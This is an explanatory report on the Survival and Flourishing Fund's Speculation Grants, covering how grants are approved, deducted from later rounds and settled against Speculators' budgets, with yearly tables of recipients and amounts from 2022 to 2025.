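# Speculation Grants of the Survival and Flourishing Fund: recipients, amounts and yearly totals

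## How a Speculation Grant is made, deducted and repaid to the Speculator's budget

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) collects and evaluates applications from organisations concerned with the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life, many of which work on the risks of advanced AI. It calls itself a "virtual fund", meaning it helps donors decide where to give. SFF started in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that had received the money from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and co-founder of Skype. Tallinn has remained the main donor. In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joined him in funding the main round.

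SFF's main grant round is called the S-process, short for "Simulation Process". A few "Recommenders" read the applications, and each estimates how much good a further dollar would do at each applicant. Software then has the Recommenders take turns directing some of the money to wherever it would do the most good by their own estimates (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The donor decides how much to defer to each Recommender and can adjust the outcome at the end. The process produces one recommended total for each organisation and takes six to eight months.

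Speculation Grants are for organisations that can't wait that long. One person, a Speculator, approves the grant, and SFF pays it. The same organisation is evaluated in the next S-process round, and the result determines both how much more the organisation gets and how much the Speculator may give away in future.

### From application to payment

Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) fill in a single form, the SFF Funding Rolling Application, which is open all year. It serves as both a request for a Speculation Grant and an entry for the next round. There is no shorter version, and *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, last updated in February 2025, says that applicants who want money faster must provide "more information, not less". Companies can apply, as can non-profits, but a non-profit needs charity status or a host charity that can take the money on its behalf, which is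 why SFF's tables have a column for the "receiving charity".

The Speculators then look through the requests. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's application announcement for 2026, Tallinn or an SFF advisor chooses the Speculators, who weigh SFF's mission, Tallinn's priorities and their own reasoning about what makes a good grant. A Speculator who likes an application can approve money for it on their own, without a vote, though SFF expects them to notify the others. If several Speculators back the same organisation, their amounts are added together.

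A grant can in principle arrive a week after the request, but SFF promises no date. Most organisations have the money within a month of approval. Some Speculators wait until the application deadline has passed so that they can compare all the applicants. They must approve a grant within two weeks after the deadline for it to count in that round. Receiving a Speculation Grant is also how organisations usually enter the round. For the 2026 main round, the application deadline was April 22 and the last day for approvals was May 6. SFF would still honour a later approval, but would settle it in the following round.

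The terms used to be stricter. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2022) capped what each approving Speculator could give an applicant at $200,000. Applicants had to request a Speculation Grant at least a week before the deadline. Late applicants couldn't get one, but now they can.

Tallinn's donations pay for the grants. Most of the money passes through SFF's donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which SFF recommends gifts. A sister company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, handles some of the other grants, such as those to for-profit companies.

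### The deduction

Suppose an organisation has received Y dollars in Speculation Grants by the time a round closes, and the round recommends a total of Z dollars for it. SFF then recommends a further payment of

max(0, Z − Y)

which is the difference between the two if Z is larger, and nothing otherwise.

For example, if the Speculation Grant is $50,000 (Y) and the total judged right in the round is $200,000 (Z), the round adds $150,000. The organisation receives $200,000 in all, a quarter of it months early.

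If the Speculation Grant (Y) is $80,000 and the recommendation (Z) is $30,000, the round adds nothing because the grant already exceeds the recommendation. The organisation keeps the full $80,000, and the $50,000 difference is the excess.

Either way, the organisation receives the larger of the two sums. The deduction ends when the round closes. If a later round recommended $100,000 for the organisation with the $50,000 excess, it would get the full $100,000, provided it had received no new Speculation Grant in the meantime.

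An applicant therefore has little financial reason to refuse a Speculation Grant. However, SFF warns that a grant judged poor in the round could harm the reputations of both the organisation and the Speculator.

### How the Speculator's budget recovers

A Speculator's budget is an entry in a spreadsheet managed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). It records how much SFF plans to listen to that person's suggestions, and the Speculator never receives the money. In SFF's example, an imaginary Speculator named Alice has a budget of $200,000 and recommends $50,000 for an imaginary Beta Institute. SFF makes the grant and subtracts $50,000 from Alice's budget, leaving $150,000. It also notes that $50,000 will be deducted from whatever amount is recommended for the institute in the next round. Finally, it records an "impact future" for Alice, which is a claim on a budget increase whose size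 depends on how the grant is evaluated in the next round.

To value that claim, SFF runs the S-process software again in an "evaluation mode" that leaves out donors other than Tallinn and, if Alice is a Recommender in the round, her figures as well. SFF measures value against the "first dollar", the most valuable dollar of Tallinn's money in the whole round, which counts as $1. It then adds up the values of the first $50,000 recommended for the Beta Institute. The sum is the grant's first-dollar value, which is less than $50,000 because later dollars do less good than the best one.

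Tallinn then picks a settlement budget, the total amount by which SFF will replenish all the Speculators with grants under evaluation. (He can also leave that choice to the S-process.) If he picks more than those grants cost, the programme as a whole grows, and if he picks less it shrinks. Two lines of arithmetic share the settlement budget out:

normalising factor = settlement budget ÷ sum of all first-dollar values

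settlement value of a grant = its first-dollar value × normalising factor

In SFF's example, Alice's grant is valued at 33,000 first dollars in the round. Tallinn sets the settlement budget at three times the sum of the first-dollar values, so the normalising factor is 3 and the grant settles at $99,000. Alice's new budget is $200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000.

With a factor of 3, a Speculator's budget gets back at least the amount of a grant if the grant's average dollar is worth at least a third of the best dollar in the round. Alice's averaged 66 cents, so her budget got back much more than she had granted. But the factor also depends on the other Speculators' grants, because once Tallinn sets the settlement budget, all the Speculators share that fixed amount.

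Suppose Alice and a second Speculator, Bob, each start with $200,000 and each approve one grant of $50,000. Tallinn sets the settlement budget at $120,000. If the round's Recommenders value each grant at 30,000 first dollars, the factor is 120,000 ÷ 60,000 = 2. If they instead value Bob's grant at 45,000 and Alice's still at 30,000, the factor falls to 120,000 ÷ 75,000 = 1.6.

| Case | Speculator | First-dollar value | Settlement value | New budget |
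|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal grants | Alice | $30,000 | $60,000 | $210,000 |
| Equal grants | Bob | $30,000 | $60,000 | $210,000 |
| Bob's grant rated higher | Alice | $30,000 | $48,000 | $198,000 |
| Bob's grant rated higher | Bob | $45,000 | $72,000 | $222,000 |

The two budgets sum to $420,000 in both cases. Alice made the same grant and got the same rating each time, but in the second case she finishes below her starting budget because Bob did better. When the settlement budget equals the amount the Speculators gave away, a Speculator's budget grows if and only if their grants are worth more per dollar than the average of all the grants under evaluation.

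The formula doesn't clearly distinguish a useless grant from a harmful one. SFF caps the value of a dollar at 1 but mentions no negative values. If the minimum is zero, a Speculator whose grant does harm loses the amount of the grant from their budget, just as if it had achieved nothing. A Speculator who cared only about growing their budget might then fund risky projects that could turn out either very well or very badly. It's hard to tell how much this matters in practice. Speculators don't have to try to grow their budgets, and SFF says that Alice may spend hers on things the round is unlikely to value. SFF also describes the procedure as a non-binding default that it may change.

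### The Speculators and the size of their budgets

The programme's budget has grown about fivefold. In 2022, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*, SFF and Tallinn selected about 20 volunteers, then called "Speculation Grantors", with a combined budget of about $4 million, or about $200,000 each. One of them, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022), had that amount and invited readers of his blog in January 2022 to pitch charities for it.

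The combined budget later rose to about $10 million, while the number of Speculators stayed at about 20, according to the forum post *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source*. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 probably accounts for much of the rise. FTX's founders had been large donors to the same kinds of organisation, and another forum post, *SFF is doubling speculation rapid grant budgets*, reports that Tallinn doubled the Speculators' budgets in response to the "extraordinary need". At least one reader understood this to mean that money was being brought forward from the next main round, without an increase in that round's own budget.

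By February 2025, about 40 Speculators had budgets totaling about $20 million. SFF says a typical budget is $400,000 per Speculator and the average is about $500,000.

These figures are budgets for recommending grants, not amounts granted. A Speculator can leave a budget unspent, or spend it and have it refilled round after round. In SFF's example, Tallinn has paid out money, yet Alice's budget is $49,000 higher than before.

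Eighteen of the roughly 40 Speculators had agreed to appear by name in February 2025. They include Andrew Critch, who established SFF with Tallinn's support, and Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure. Critch and Habryka designed the programme's process and software together. The group also includes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The other named Speculators are Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, David "davidad" Dalrymple, Bálint Gyevnar, David Kristoffersson, David Krueger, Steve Omohundro, Justin Shovelain, Irene Solaiman, Jessica Taylor, Deger Turan and Nell Watson.

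### Where SFF records the grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes Speculation Grants in two forms. The standalone list, on its page about the first group of Speculators, has 24 early grants. The list gives the organisation, amount, receiving charity and purpose (nearly always "general support") for each grant, but no dates.

The other form is the round table, which SFF issues with the results of each S-process round. It shows the recommendation for each organisation and, in parentheses, any Speculation Grant that came before it. In the table for the first half of 2022 (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2022), the entry for 1Day Sooner, a charity that advocates for volunteers in medical trials, is "$500,000 ($75,000)". The $75,000 is part of the $500,000, so $425,000 remained to be paid. The standalone list appears to show the same $75,000 as two grants, of $50,000 and $25,000.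 Adding the amounts in parentheses to the recommendations, or the standalone list to the round tables, would therefore count money twice.

Each round's table mostly lists the organisations that the round recommended, so a group that got a Speculation Grant but no later recommendation may be missing from it. The largest single grant on the standalone list, $250,000 to Silent Cry, Inc., does not appear in the table for the first half of 2022 or in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022). Later announcements give a little more detail on totals. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives separate sums for Speculation Grants already paid, for those still pending and for the excess.

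The Survival and Flourishing Fund's home page also has a master list of recommendations since 2019, but it doesn't mark Speculation Grants, so it can mislead anyone looking for them. For example, it lists $80,000 for the Foresight Institute in the first half of 2022, while the table for that round lists a $15,000 recommendation and an $80,000 Speculation Grant.

Neither the standalone list nor the round tables identify the Speculator who approved each grant. For example, the standalone list includes $100,000 for Yampolskiy's own research group at the University of Louisville, but it doesn't show who approved the grant or whether Yampolskiy was a Speculator at the time. Aaronson chose to take pitches in public blog comments as well as by email, and promised to fund a charity only if no other Speculator did so first.

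## Recipients and amounts in 2022 and 2023

SFF's published Speculation Grants for 2022 and 2023 add up to about $8.2 million. The 2023 total was about two and a half times the 2022 total, mainly because the grants got bigger. The median entry rose from $50,000 to $175,000.

| Where the grants appear | Entries | Sum of entries | Counted here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone list | 24 | $1,705,000 | $1,705,000 |
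| Round table, first half of 2022 | 9 | $735,000 | $0 (all on the standalone list) |
| Round table, second half of 2022 | 6 | $667,325 | $667,325 |
| Total for 2022 | | | $2,372,325 |
| Round table, first half of 2023 | 11 | $2,170,000 | $2,170,000 |
| Round table, second half of 2023 | 12 | $3,702,645 | $3,702,645 |
| Total for 2023 | | | $5,872,645 |
| Total for both years | | | $8,244,970 |

SFF may have listed two of these grants twice. If so, the total is too high by up to $113,645.

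Grants are listed by the year of their round because SFF doesn't publish payment dates. Some grants in the table for early 2023 probably went out in late 2022, after FTX collapsed.

The main rounds grew at a similar pace. They distributed about $18 million in 2022 and $42 million in 2023, according to *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The Speculation Grants were equivalent to 13% of the main rounds' total in 2022 and 14% in 2023.

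### The standalone list

The 24 grants on the standalone list went to 20 recipients. They range from $10,000 to $250,000, with a median of $40,000.

| Field | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Language Model Safety Fund | $340,000 (two grants) |
| AI safety | Roman Yampolskiy's research group, University of Louisville | $100,000 |
| Science and technology | PARPA | $110,000 |
| Science and technology | Convergent Research | $100,000 |
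| Science and technology | Foresight Institute | $80,000 |
| Science and technology | Topos Institute | $50,000 |
| Mathematics and science education | Mathematics Foundation of America | $57,000 |
| Mathematics and science education | AddisCoder | $30,000 |
| Mathematics and science education | Eugene Math Circle | $30,000 |
| Mathematics and science education | Maine School of Science and Mathematics | $30,000 |
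| Mathematics and science education | Summer Science Program | $13,000 |
| Mathematics and science education | The Art of Problem Solving Initiative | $10,000 |
| Mathematics and science education | MISE Foundation, Ghana | $10,000 |
| Mathematics and science education | Number Champions | $10,000 |
| Criminal justice | Silent Cry | $250,000 |
| Institutions | Effective Institutions Project | $190,000 (three grants) |
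| Medical trials | 1Day Sooner | $75,000 (two grants) |
| Other | Second Foundation | $180,000 |
| Other | Cave Exploration Society | $20,000 |
| Other | The Modern Agriculture Foundation | $20,000 |

About a quarter of the money, $440,000, went to the two AI safety groups, most of it to the Language Model Safety Fund. The AI researcher Ethan Perez led this project, which studied how language models come to behave in ways their developers don't want. He planned to hire four engineers. Good Ventures, a foundation that Moskovitz co-founded, also backed the project and lists a grant of $425,800 for salaries and equipment.

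The largest single grant went to Silent Cry, a New York charity with no obvious connection to AI or human survival. Charity Navigator's *Silent Cry* describes the charity's mission as helping people affected by the criminal justice system, mass incarceration and violent crime, for example through counselling. Shawanna Vaughn founded the charity. According to the magazine Honeysuckle (2023), it also campaigns for prison reform and for wider recognition of "Post-Traumatic Prison Disorder".

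Eight grants totaling $190,000 supported mathematics and science education. The recipients included AddisCoder, which teaches programming to secondary-school students in Ethiopia, and the Mathematics Foundation of America, which runs a summer camp for teenagers who are keen on mathematics. A single Speculator with a $200,000 budget could have made all eight grants.

Several other recipients were trying new ways of organising research. PARPA was Ben Reinhardt's plan for a private version of ARPA, the US defence research agency now called DARPA. According to the Foresight Institute's *FRO & PARPA*, Reinhardt wanted to take on projects that involved too much research for a startup and too much engineering for a university, and some that were "too weird for the government". Convergent Research sets up temporary organisations that each build one scientific tool or dataset.

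In a notice attached to the list, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says that the grants "may or may not align with the long-term vision of SFF" or with the S-process, because individuals selected them, not a committee representing the fund. The list is therefore better evidence of what some of the first Speculators cared about than of SFF's priorities.

### The two rounds of 2022

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (2022) table for the first half of the year lists nine Speculation Grants totaling $735,000. All nine are already on the standalone list, so they add nothing to the tally. They take up 11 lines there because 1Day Sooner and the Language Model Safety Fund each have two lines, which the table combines into one amount for each recipient.

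The Survival and Flourishing Fund asked for requests by February 21, 2022, and planned to pay most of the grants by April 7, according to its *SFF-2022-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement*. The nine listed grants probably went out around then.

The other 13 lines, worth $970,000, are harder to date. PARPA's $110,000 was probably also an early grant, because the table for the second half of 2022 lists a recommendation for PARPA but no Speculation Grant in parentheses. This would make sense if SFF had already settled the grant in the previous round and the deduction no longer applied.

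The table for the second half of 2022 has six Speculation Grants, and none of them is on the standalone list:

| Recipient | Work | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Runs the LessWrong forum and other projects on AI risk | $400,000 |
| Rationality Meetups | Supports local groups interested in better reasoning | $140,000 |
| The Center for Election Science | Promotes alternative voting methods | $50,000 |
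| Pronatalist.org | Argues for higher birth rates | $50,000 |
| Elizabeth Van Nostrand | Independent research | $13,680 |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | Research on China and technology policy | $13,645 |

Lightcone, Rationality Meetups and Van Nostrand received their money through the same host charity, the Center for Applied Rationality. Together they account for 83% of the total.

Under the $200,000 limit, Lightcone's $400,000 must have come from at least two Speculators. Even if Habryka, who runs Lightcone, was one of them, another Speculator must have agreed.

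### The first half of 2023

In the first half of 2023, 11 Speculation Grants came to $2,170,000, more than three times the total in the previous round's table. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists them as follows:

| Recipient | Work | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Church Lab Meiosis Team | Reproductive biology | $401,000 |
| FAR AI, for its "Labs" | AI safety research | $380,000 |
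| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | AI policy research | $315,000 |
| PIBBSS | Brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety | $200,000 |
| FAR AI, general support | AI safety research | $170,000 |
| Center for Strategic and International Studies | AI governance project at a Washington think tank | $155,000 |
| BERI-CHAI Collaboration | Supports an AI safety centre at UC Berkeley | $150,000 |
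| AI Objectives Institute | Research on AI and collective decisions | $140,000 |
| Roman Yampolskiy's research group | AI safety research | $115,000 |
| Institute for Advanced Consciousness Studies | Consciousness research | $75,000 |
| Topos Institute | Mathematics and its uses in science and software | $69,000 |

About three-quarters of this money went to work on AI safety or governance, compared with a quarter on the standalone list. None of it went to school mathematics or criminal justice. But the biggest grant went to a project outside AI, the Church Lab Meiosis Team in geneticist George Church's laboratory.

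The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement* kept the limit on a grant at $200,000 for each Speculator who approved it. The largest grants in this round therefore needed approval from more than one Speculator, with at least three for the Church team and at least two for GovAI.

Yampolskiy's $115,000 is one of the two possible duplicates, because it might include the $100,000 on the standalone list, with $15,000 added later. Neither of the 2022 tables lists the group, so they don't settle this. But the timing of the other grants on the standalone list suggests that SFF made the $100,000 grant in early 2022. If so, its deduction should have ended long before this round, which makes two separate grants more likely. The tally therefore counts both.

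### The second half of 2023

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists 12 Speculation Grants for the second half of the year, totaling $3,702,645. Four recipients account for $2,552,000 of this, or 69%.

| Recipient | Work | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| SERI MATS | Pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors | $885,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Political advocacy on AI safety | $600,000 |
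| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | UK think tank on extreme risks | $577,000 |
| Apollo Research | Tests AI models for deception | $490,000 |
| Orthogonal | AI safety research | $275,000 |
| Wytham Abbey | Conference venue near Oxford | $275,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Runs the LessWrong forum and other projects on AI risk | $250,000 |
| Rethink Priorities, AI governance team | AI policy research | $175,000 |
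| AI Impacts | Research on the future of AI | $72,000 |
| Topos Institute | Mathematics and its uses in science and software | $70,000 |
| SLT Summit organizers | Event on a mathematical theory of machine learning | $20,000 |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | Research on China and technology policy | $13,645 |

The last entry is the other possible duplicate. The table for the second half of 2022 also lists $13,645 for the Oxford China Policy Lab, and two separate grants of such an odd sum seem unlikely. Leaving out the entry in this round would lower the round's total to $3,689,000.

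The rules had loosened by this time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* gave no dollar limit per Speculator, though SFF may have either dropped the limit or just left it out. Under the earlier limit, SERI MATS would have needed five backers. The announcement also opened the round to for-profit companies for the first time, and it no longer ruled out Speculation Grants for late applicants, although SFF wouldn't settle those grants in the current round.

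#### Lightspeed Grants

This round's table is harder to read than the earlier ones because it also includes money from Lightspeed Grants, a parallel programme that Lightcone launched in June 2023 with Tallinn as its main funder. Habryka's *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* (2023) lists its aims as an application that takes one or two hours and an answer within 60 days. The programme accepted applications from individuals as well as organisations and had about five evaluators of its own, none of whom took part in the SFF rounds just before and after it.

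Applicants who couldn't wait 60 days could ask for a "venture grant", and Lightspeed promised them an answer within 14 days. Lightspeed had no fast grantmakers of its own yet, so it let SFF's Speculators spend their SFF balances on Lightspeed applicants. Habryka said this was quicker than setting up a new group, which Lightspeed planned to do for its next round. As at SFF, a later evaluation would raise or lower the budget of whoever approved the grant.

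More than 200 applicants asked Lightspeed to consider them for both a venture grant and a normal one. SFF's table doesn't show which Speculation Grants, if any, began as venture grants, so it's unclear how much of the Speculators' money Lightspeed used.

The table puts several kinds of payment in parentheses and distinguishes them by symbol. A dagger (†) marks a Speculation Grant. A double dagger (‡) marks the first instalment of a grant that Lightspeed's own evaluators recommended, and that instalment is already included in the Lightspeed total printed beside it. The ‡ amounts add up to about $5.7 million, so counting them as Speculation Grants would raise the round's total from the correct $3.7 million to $9.4 million.

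Orthogonal's row shows how the payments combine. Lightspeed recommended $493,000, with a first instalment of $438,000 and a second of $55,000. Orthogonal also had a Speculation Grant of $275,000, while SFF's own round recommended nothing. The Speculation Grant replaced the smaller second instalment but not the first, so Orthogonal was due $438,000 + $275,000 = $713,000.

Another amount in parentheses, $1,000,000 to the physicist Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was a direct gift from Tallinn, not a Speculation Grant. SFF marks it with a different symbol (§).

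#### Checking the total

This reading of the table agrees with SFF's report that the Speculation Grants and the gift to MIT together exceeded the recommendations by $2.51 million. Subtracting from each row what SFF's round recommended that Tallinn give, along with any second instalment from Lightspeed, gives a total excess of $1,733,827 for the Speculation Grants. MIT received $777,000 more than the $223,000 the round had recommended for it. The two excesses add up to $2,510,827.

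Nearly half of the Speculation Grant money in this round was therefore excess, though this doesn't mean the evaluators thought poorly of all the recipients. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience accounts for $517,000 of the excess because SFF deducts Speculation Grants only from Tallinn's share, and the round recommended only $60,000 for the Centre from Tallinn. It also recommended $769,000 for the Centre from the round's other funder, the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from advanced technology.

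SFF's master list of recommendations leaves out this excess. It lists $345,000 for SERI MATS, the sum of the SFF and Lightspeed recommendations, although the Speculation Grant alone was $885,000.

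## Recipients, amounts and yearly totals from 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, a Speculation Grant has been the normal way to enter SFF's main round as well as a source of fast money. The number of grants in the round tables rose from 23 in 2023 to 71 in 2024 and 82 in 2025. Most of the 2024 grants were small, so the yearly total fell from $5.9 million in 2023 to $4.8 million in 2024, before rising to $7.7 million in 2025.

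### The eligibility rule

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) first required applicants to request a Speculation Grant in its 2024 round, and warned that it would discard applications without a request (*SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, 2024). SFF called getting the grant a "prerequisite" for the round, but also let Recommenders evaluate applicants who hadn't received one.

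According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 application page, a Speculation Grant guarantees that an application is eligible. A Recommender can also "whitelist" an application without one, though this is rare. Recommenders have to skim every application with a Speculation Grant, but they don't have to evaluate it fully.

The same page says that "over 95% of applications evaluated in past rounds" received a Speculation Grant. The figure is this high largely because applications without a grant are mostly not evaluated. SFF doesn't publish the share of all applicants who receive one. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) says it notifies unsuccessful applicants once the deadline for approvals has passed, so some applicants don't receive a grant.

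In the round tables, 71 of the 80 entries for 2024 (89%) and 82 of the 88 for 2025 (93%) have a Speculation Grant. Eight of the nine 2024 entries without one had support from the Fairness Track, a group of three Recommenders that SFF added that year to fund uses of AI that help disadvantaged people. The track recommended $1.87 million for these eight, more than four-fifths of its total. Its Recommenders may have brought in applicants whom the Speculators had passed over. The table may also leave out some Speculation Grants, which would make the 2024 total too low.

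### Many small grants and a few large ones

SFF told Speculators in 2024 to review applications "as normal" despite the new rule, but the median grant still fell from $175,000 in 2023 to $20,000 in 2024. Of the 71 grants in 2024, 40 were for exactly $10,000 or $20,000.

| Size of grant | Grants in 2024 | Sum | Grants in 2025 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 to $20,000 | 42 | $624,720 | 20 | $324,190 |
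| Over $20,000 but under $100,000 | 18 | $799,256 | 38 | $1,885,000 |
| $100,000 to $199,999 | 5 | $690,000 | 9 | $1,180,000 |
| $200,000 or more | 6 | $2,720,000 | 15 | $4,282,911 |
| Total | 71 | $4,833,976 | 82 | $7,672,101 |

This is probably because a Speculator could now get an applicant into the round for $10,000 and leave the Recommenders to decide how much to give it. Many of the small grants went to organisations that needed far more. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, got $10,000 from the Speculators in a round where it was recommended for $522,000. No grant in either year was below $10,000, so SFF may have a minimum.

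Small grants were less common in 2025, when the median rose to $40,000 and only 18 grants were for exactly $10,000 or $20,000. Some of the $30,000 and $40,000 entries may combine several $10,000 approvals.

The large grants still account for most of the money. Those of $200,000 or more made up 56% of the total in both years.

### How the recipients are sorted

SFF publishes no categories, so the tables below put each recipient in one field according to its main work:

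- **Technical AI safety:** research on understanding, testing and securing AI systems, or on making them safe
- **Governance and policy:** research, legal work and advocacy on how society should handle AI or other catastrophic risks
- **Field-building:** training, hosting, connecting or funding people who work on these risks
- **Forecasting and communication:** predicting future developments or explaining the risks to the public
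- **Biosecurity:** preventing or countering dangerous pandemics
- **Other:** everything else, including recipients whose field is unclear

Some of the category choices are debatable. The tables count the Center for AI Safety as technical, though it does both research and field-building. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was long known for technical research but has recently focused on warning the public and policymakers, so the tables list it under communication.

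### The 2024 grants

The 71 grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) total $4,833,976. Calculations from the table give $3,986,720 in Speculation Grants that counted towards recommendations and $847,256 in excess of them. These amounts match SFF's headline figures of $3.99 million and $0.85 million, which add up to slightly more than the exact total because of rounding.

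| Field | Total | Grants over $20,000 | Grants of $20,000 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and policy | $2,349,720 (49%) | Center for AI Safety Action Fund $1,120,000; Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab $480,000; Effective Institutions Project $210,000; Centre for Long-Term Resilience $110,000; The Future Society $50,000; Safe AI Forum $40,000; Institute for AI Policy and Strategy $30,000; Foundation for American Innovation $25,000; SaferAI $25,000 | $20,000 each: AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme, AI Standards Lab, Center for Law and AI Risk, Convergence, Global Shield, Legal Safety Lab, Simon Institute. $19,720: Psychosecurity Ethics. $10,000 each: AI Policy Institute, Center for AI Policy, Encode Justice, Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Good Ancestors Policy, Langsikt, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, The Midas Project, Oxford China Policy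 Lab, Pour Demain |
| Other | $810,000 (17%) | Mathematical Metaphysics Institute $260,000; Macrostrategy Research Initiative $170,000; Topos Institute $120,000; Palladium Magazine $100,000; MSEP Project $85,000; Rethink Priorities $25,000 | $20,000: Charter Cities Institute. $10,000 each: Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, Balsa Policy Institute, Foresight Institute |
| Field-building | $655,000 (14%) | Lightcone Infrastructure $420,000; Manifund $60,000; MATS $55,000 | $20,000 each: AI Risk Mitigation Fund, Apart Research, Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, CeSIA, Talos Network. $10,000 each: Impact Academy, Longview Philanthropy |
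| Technical AI safety | $585,000 (12%) | Palisade Research $230,000; Alignment Research Center $50,000; Center for AI Safety $50,000; Simplex $45,000; Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group $40,000; Timaeus $40,000 | $20,000 each: Decode Research, Eisenstat Research Directions, FAR AI, Meaning Alignment Institute, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR). $10,000 each: AGI Inherent Non-Safety, Apollo Research, BERI-DMIP Collaboration |
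| Forecasting and communication | $369,256 (8%) | AI Futures Project $190,000; AI Safety Info $60,000; Technology Strategy Roleplay $49,256; MIRI $40,000 | $10,000 each: Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, Sentinel, Tarbell Fellowship |
| Biosecurity | $65,000 (1%) | SecureBio $30,000 | $20,000: SecureDNA. $15,000: Blueprint Biosecurity |

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, received $1,120,000, which was almost half of the governance money and the largest Speculation Grant in any of the tables from 2022 to 2025. If the Speculators had the $400,000 budgets that SFF described as typical in early 2025, at least three must have contributed.

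The next largest grant went to the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab at the Australian National University, where philosophers study the ethics and politics of AI. The lab could also be classified under technical AI safety, which would raise that field's share from 12% to 22%.

Lightcone received nearly two-thirds of the field-building money. The largest technical grant went to Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, such as hacking. The AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about how advanced AI might develop, received about half of the forecasting money.

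### The 2025 grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists 82 Speculation Grants for 2025, totaling $7,672,101. They range from $10,000 to $520,000.

| Field | Total | Grants over $20,000 | Grants of $20,000 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and policy | $3,059,000 (40%) | Secure AI Project $520,000; RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center $490,000; Center for AI Safety Action Fund $285,000; Encode $234,000; ILINA Program $210,000; AI Policy Institute $200,000; AI Lab Watch $170,000; Foundation for American Innovation $130,000; AI & Democracy Foundation $110,000; Oxford China Policy Lab $100,000; SaferAI $90,000; Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience $60,000; GovAI $60,000. $40,000 each: Centre for AI Security and Access, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Forethought, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, Modeling Cooperation. $30,000 each: Legal Safety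 Lab, Odyssean Institute, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Simon Institute | $20,000 each: Effective Institutions Project, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. $10,000 each: AI Standards Lab, BERI-CLTC Collaboration, The Future Society, Rethink Priorities' AI strategy team |
| Technical AI safety | $2,078,911 (27%) | Center for AI Safety $433,911; James Payor $210,000; Palisade Research $205,000; FAR AI $200,000; John Wentworth $200,000; Ulyssean $170,000; David Lorell $130,000; METR $120,000; Timaeus $70,000; Meaning Alignment Institute $60,000; Computational Rational Agents Laboratory $50,000; Angelina Wang's lab at Cornell $40,000. $30,000 each: Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group, EthicsNet, Flourishing Future Foundation, Live Theory, Toronto NLP Group | $20,000 each: Agent Foundations Field Network, Eisenstat Research Program |
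| Other | $1,478,240 (19%) | Vitalism Charity Project $340,000; Ovelle Bio $305,000; Mathematical Metaphysics Institute $235,000; Open Memetics Institute $100,000; Missing Measures $90,000; Plurality Institute $90,000; Macrostrategy Research Initiative $80,000; Medronho $70,000; Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters $40,000. $30,000 each: Foresight Institute, Mindstream Project, Topos Institute | $20,000: Augur. $18,240: Zig Zag Technology |
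| Forecasting and communication | $510,950 (7%) | MIRI $215,000; AI Futures Project $95,000; Metaculus $65,000; Center for Humane Technology $50,000; Amplifying AI Safety $30,000 | $20,000 each: Sage Future, Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. $15,950: The Millennium Project |
| Field-building | $435,000 (6%) | Lightcone Infrastructure $150,000; MATS $95,000; Catalyze Impact $40,000; Centre for Effective Altruism $40,000; Singapore AI Safety Hub $30,000 | $20,000 each: AI Safety Camp, PIBBSS, Seldon Labs. $10,000 each: Alignment Ecosystem Development, FABRIC |
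| Biosecurity | $110,000 (1%) | SecureDNA $80,000 | $20,000: SecureBio. $10,000: Panoplia Laboratories |

The two largest grants went to governance groups, the Secure AI Project (which promotes laws on AI safety) and RAND (a large American think tank). Funding for technical AI safety increased the most, to about three and a half times its 2024 total. Three independent researchers (Payor, Wentworth and Lorell) received $540,000 of that money through host charities.

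The "other" group includes some projects that have little to do with AI, such as Ovelle Bio, a company trying to grow human eggs from stem cells, and the Vitalism Charity Project, which campaigns against ageing and death. At least two of the round's Recommenders publicly disendorsed the recommendation for Ovelle. That didn't block it, because the S-Process is designed to favour projects that at least one Recommender is excited about.

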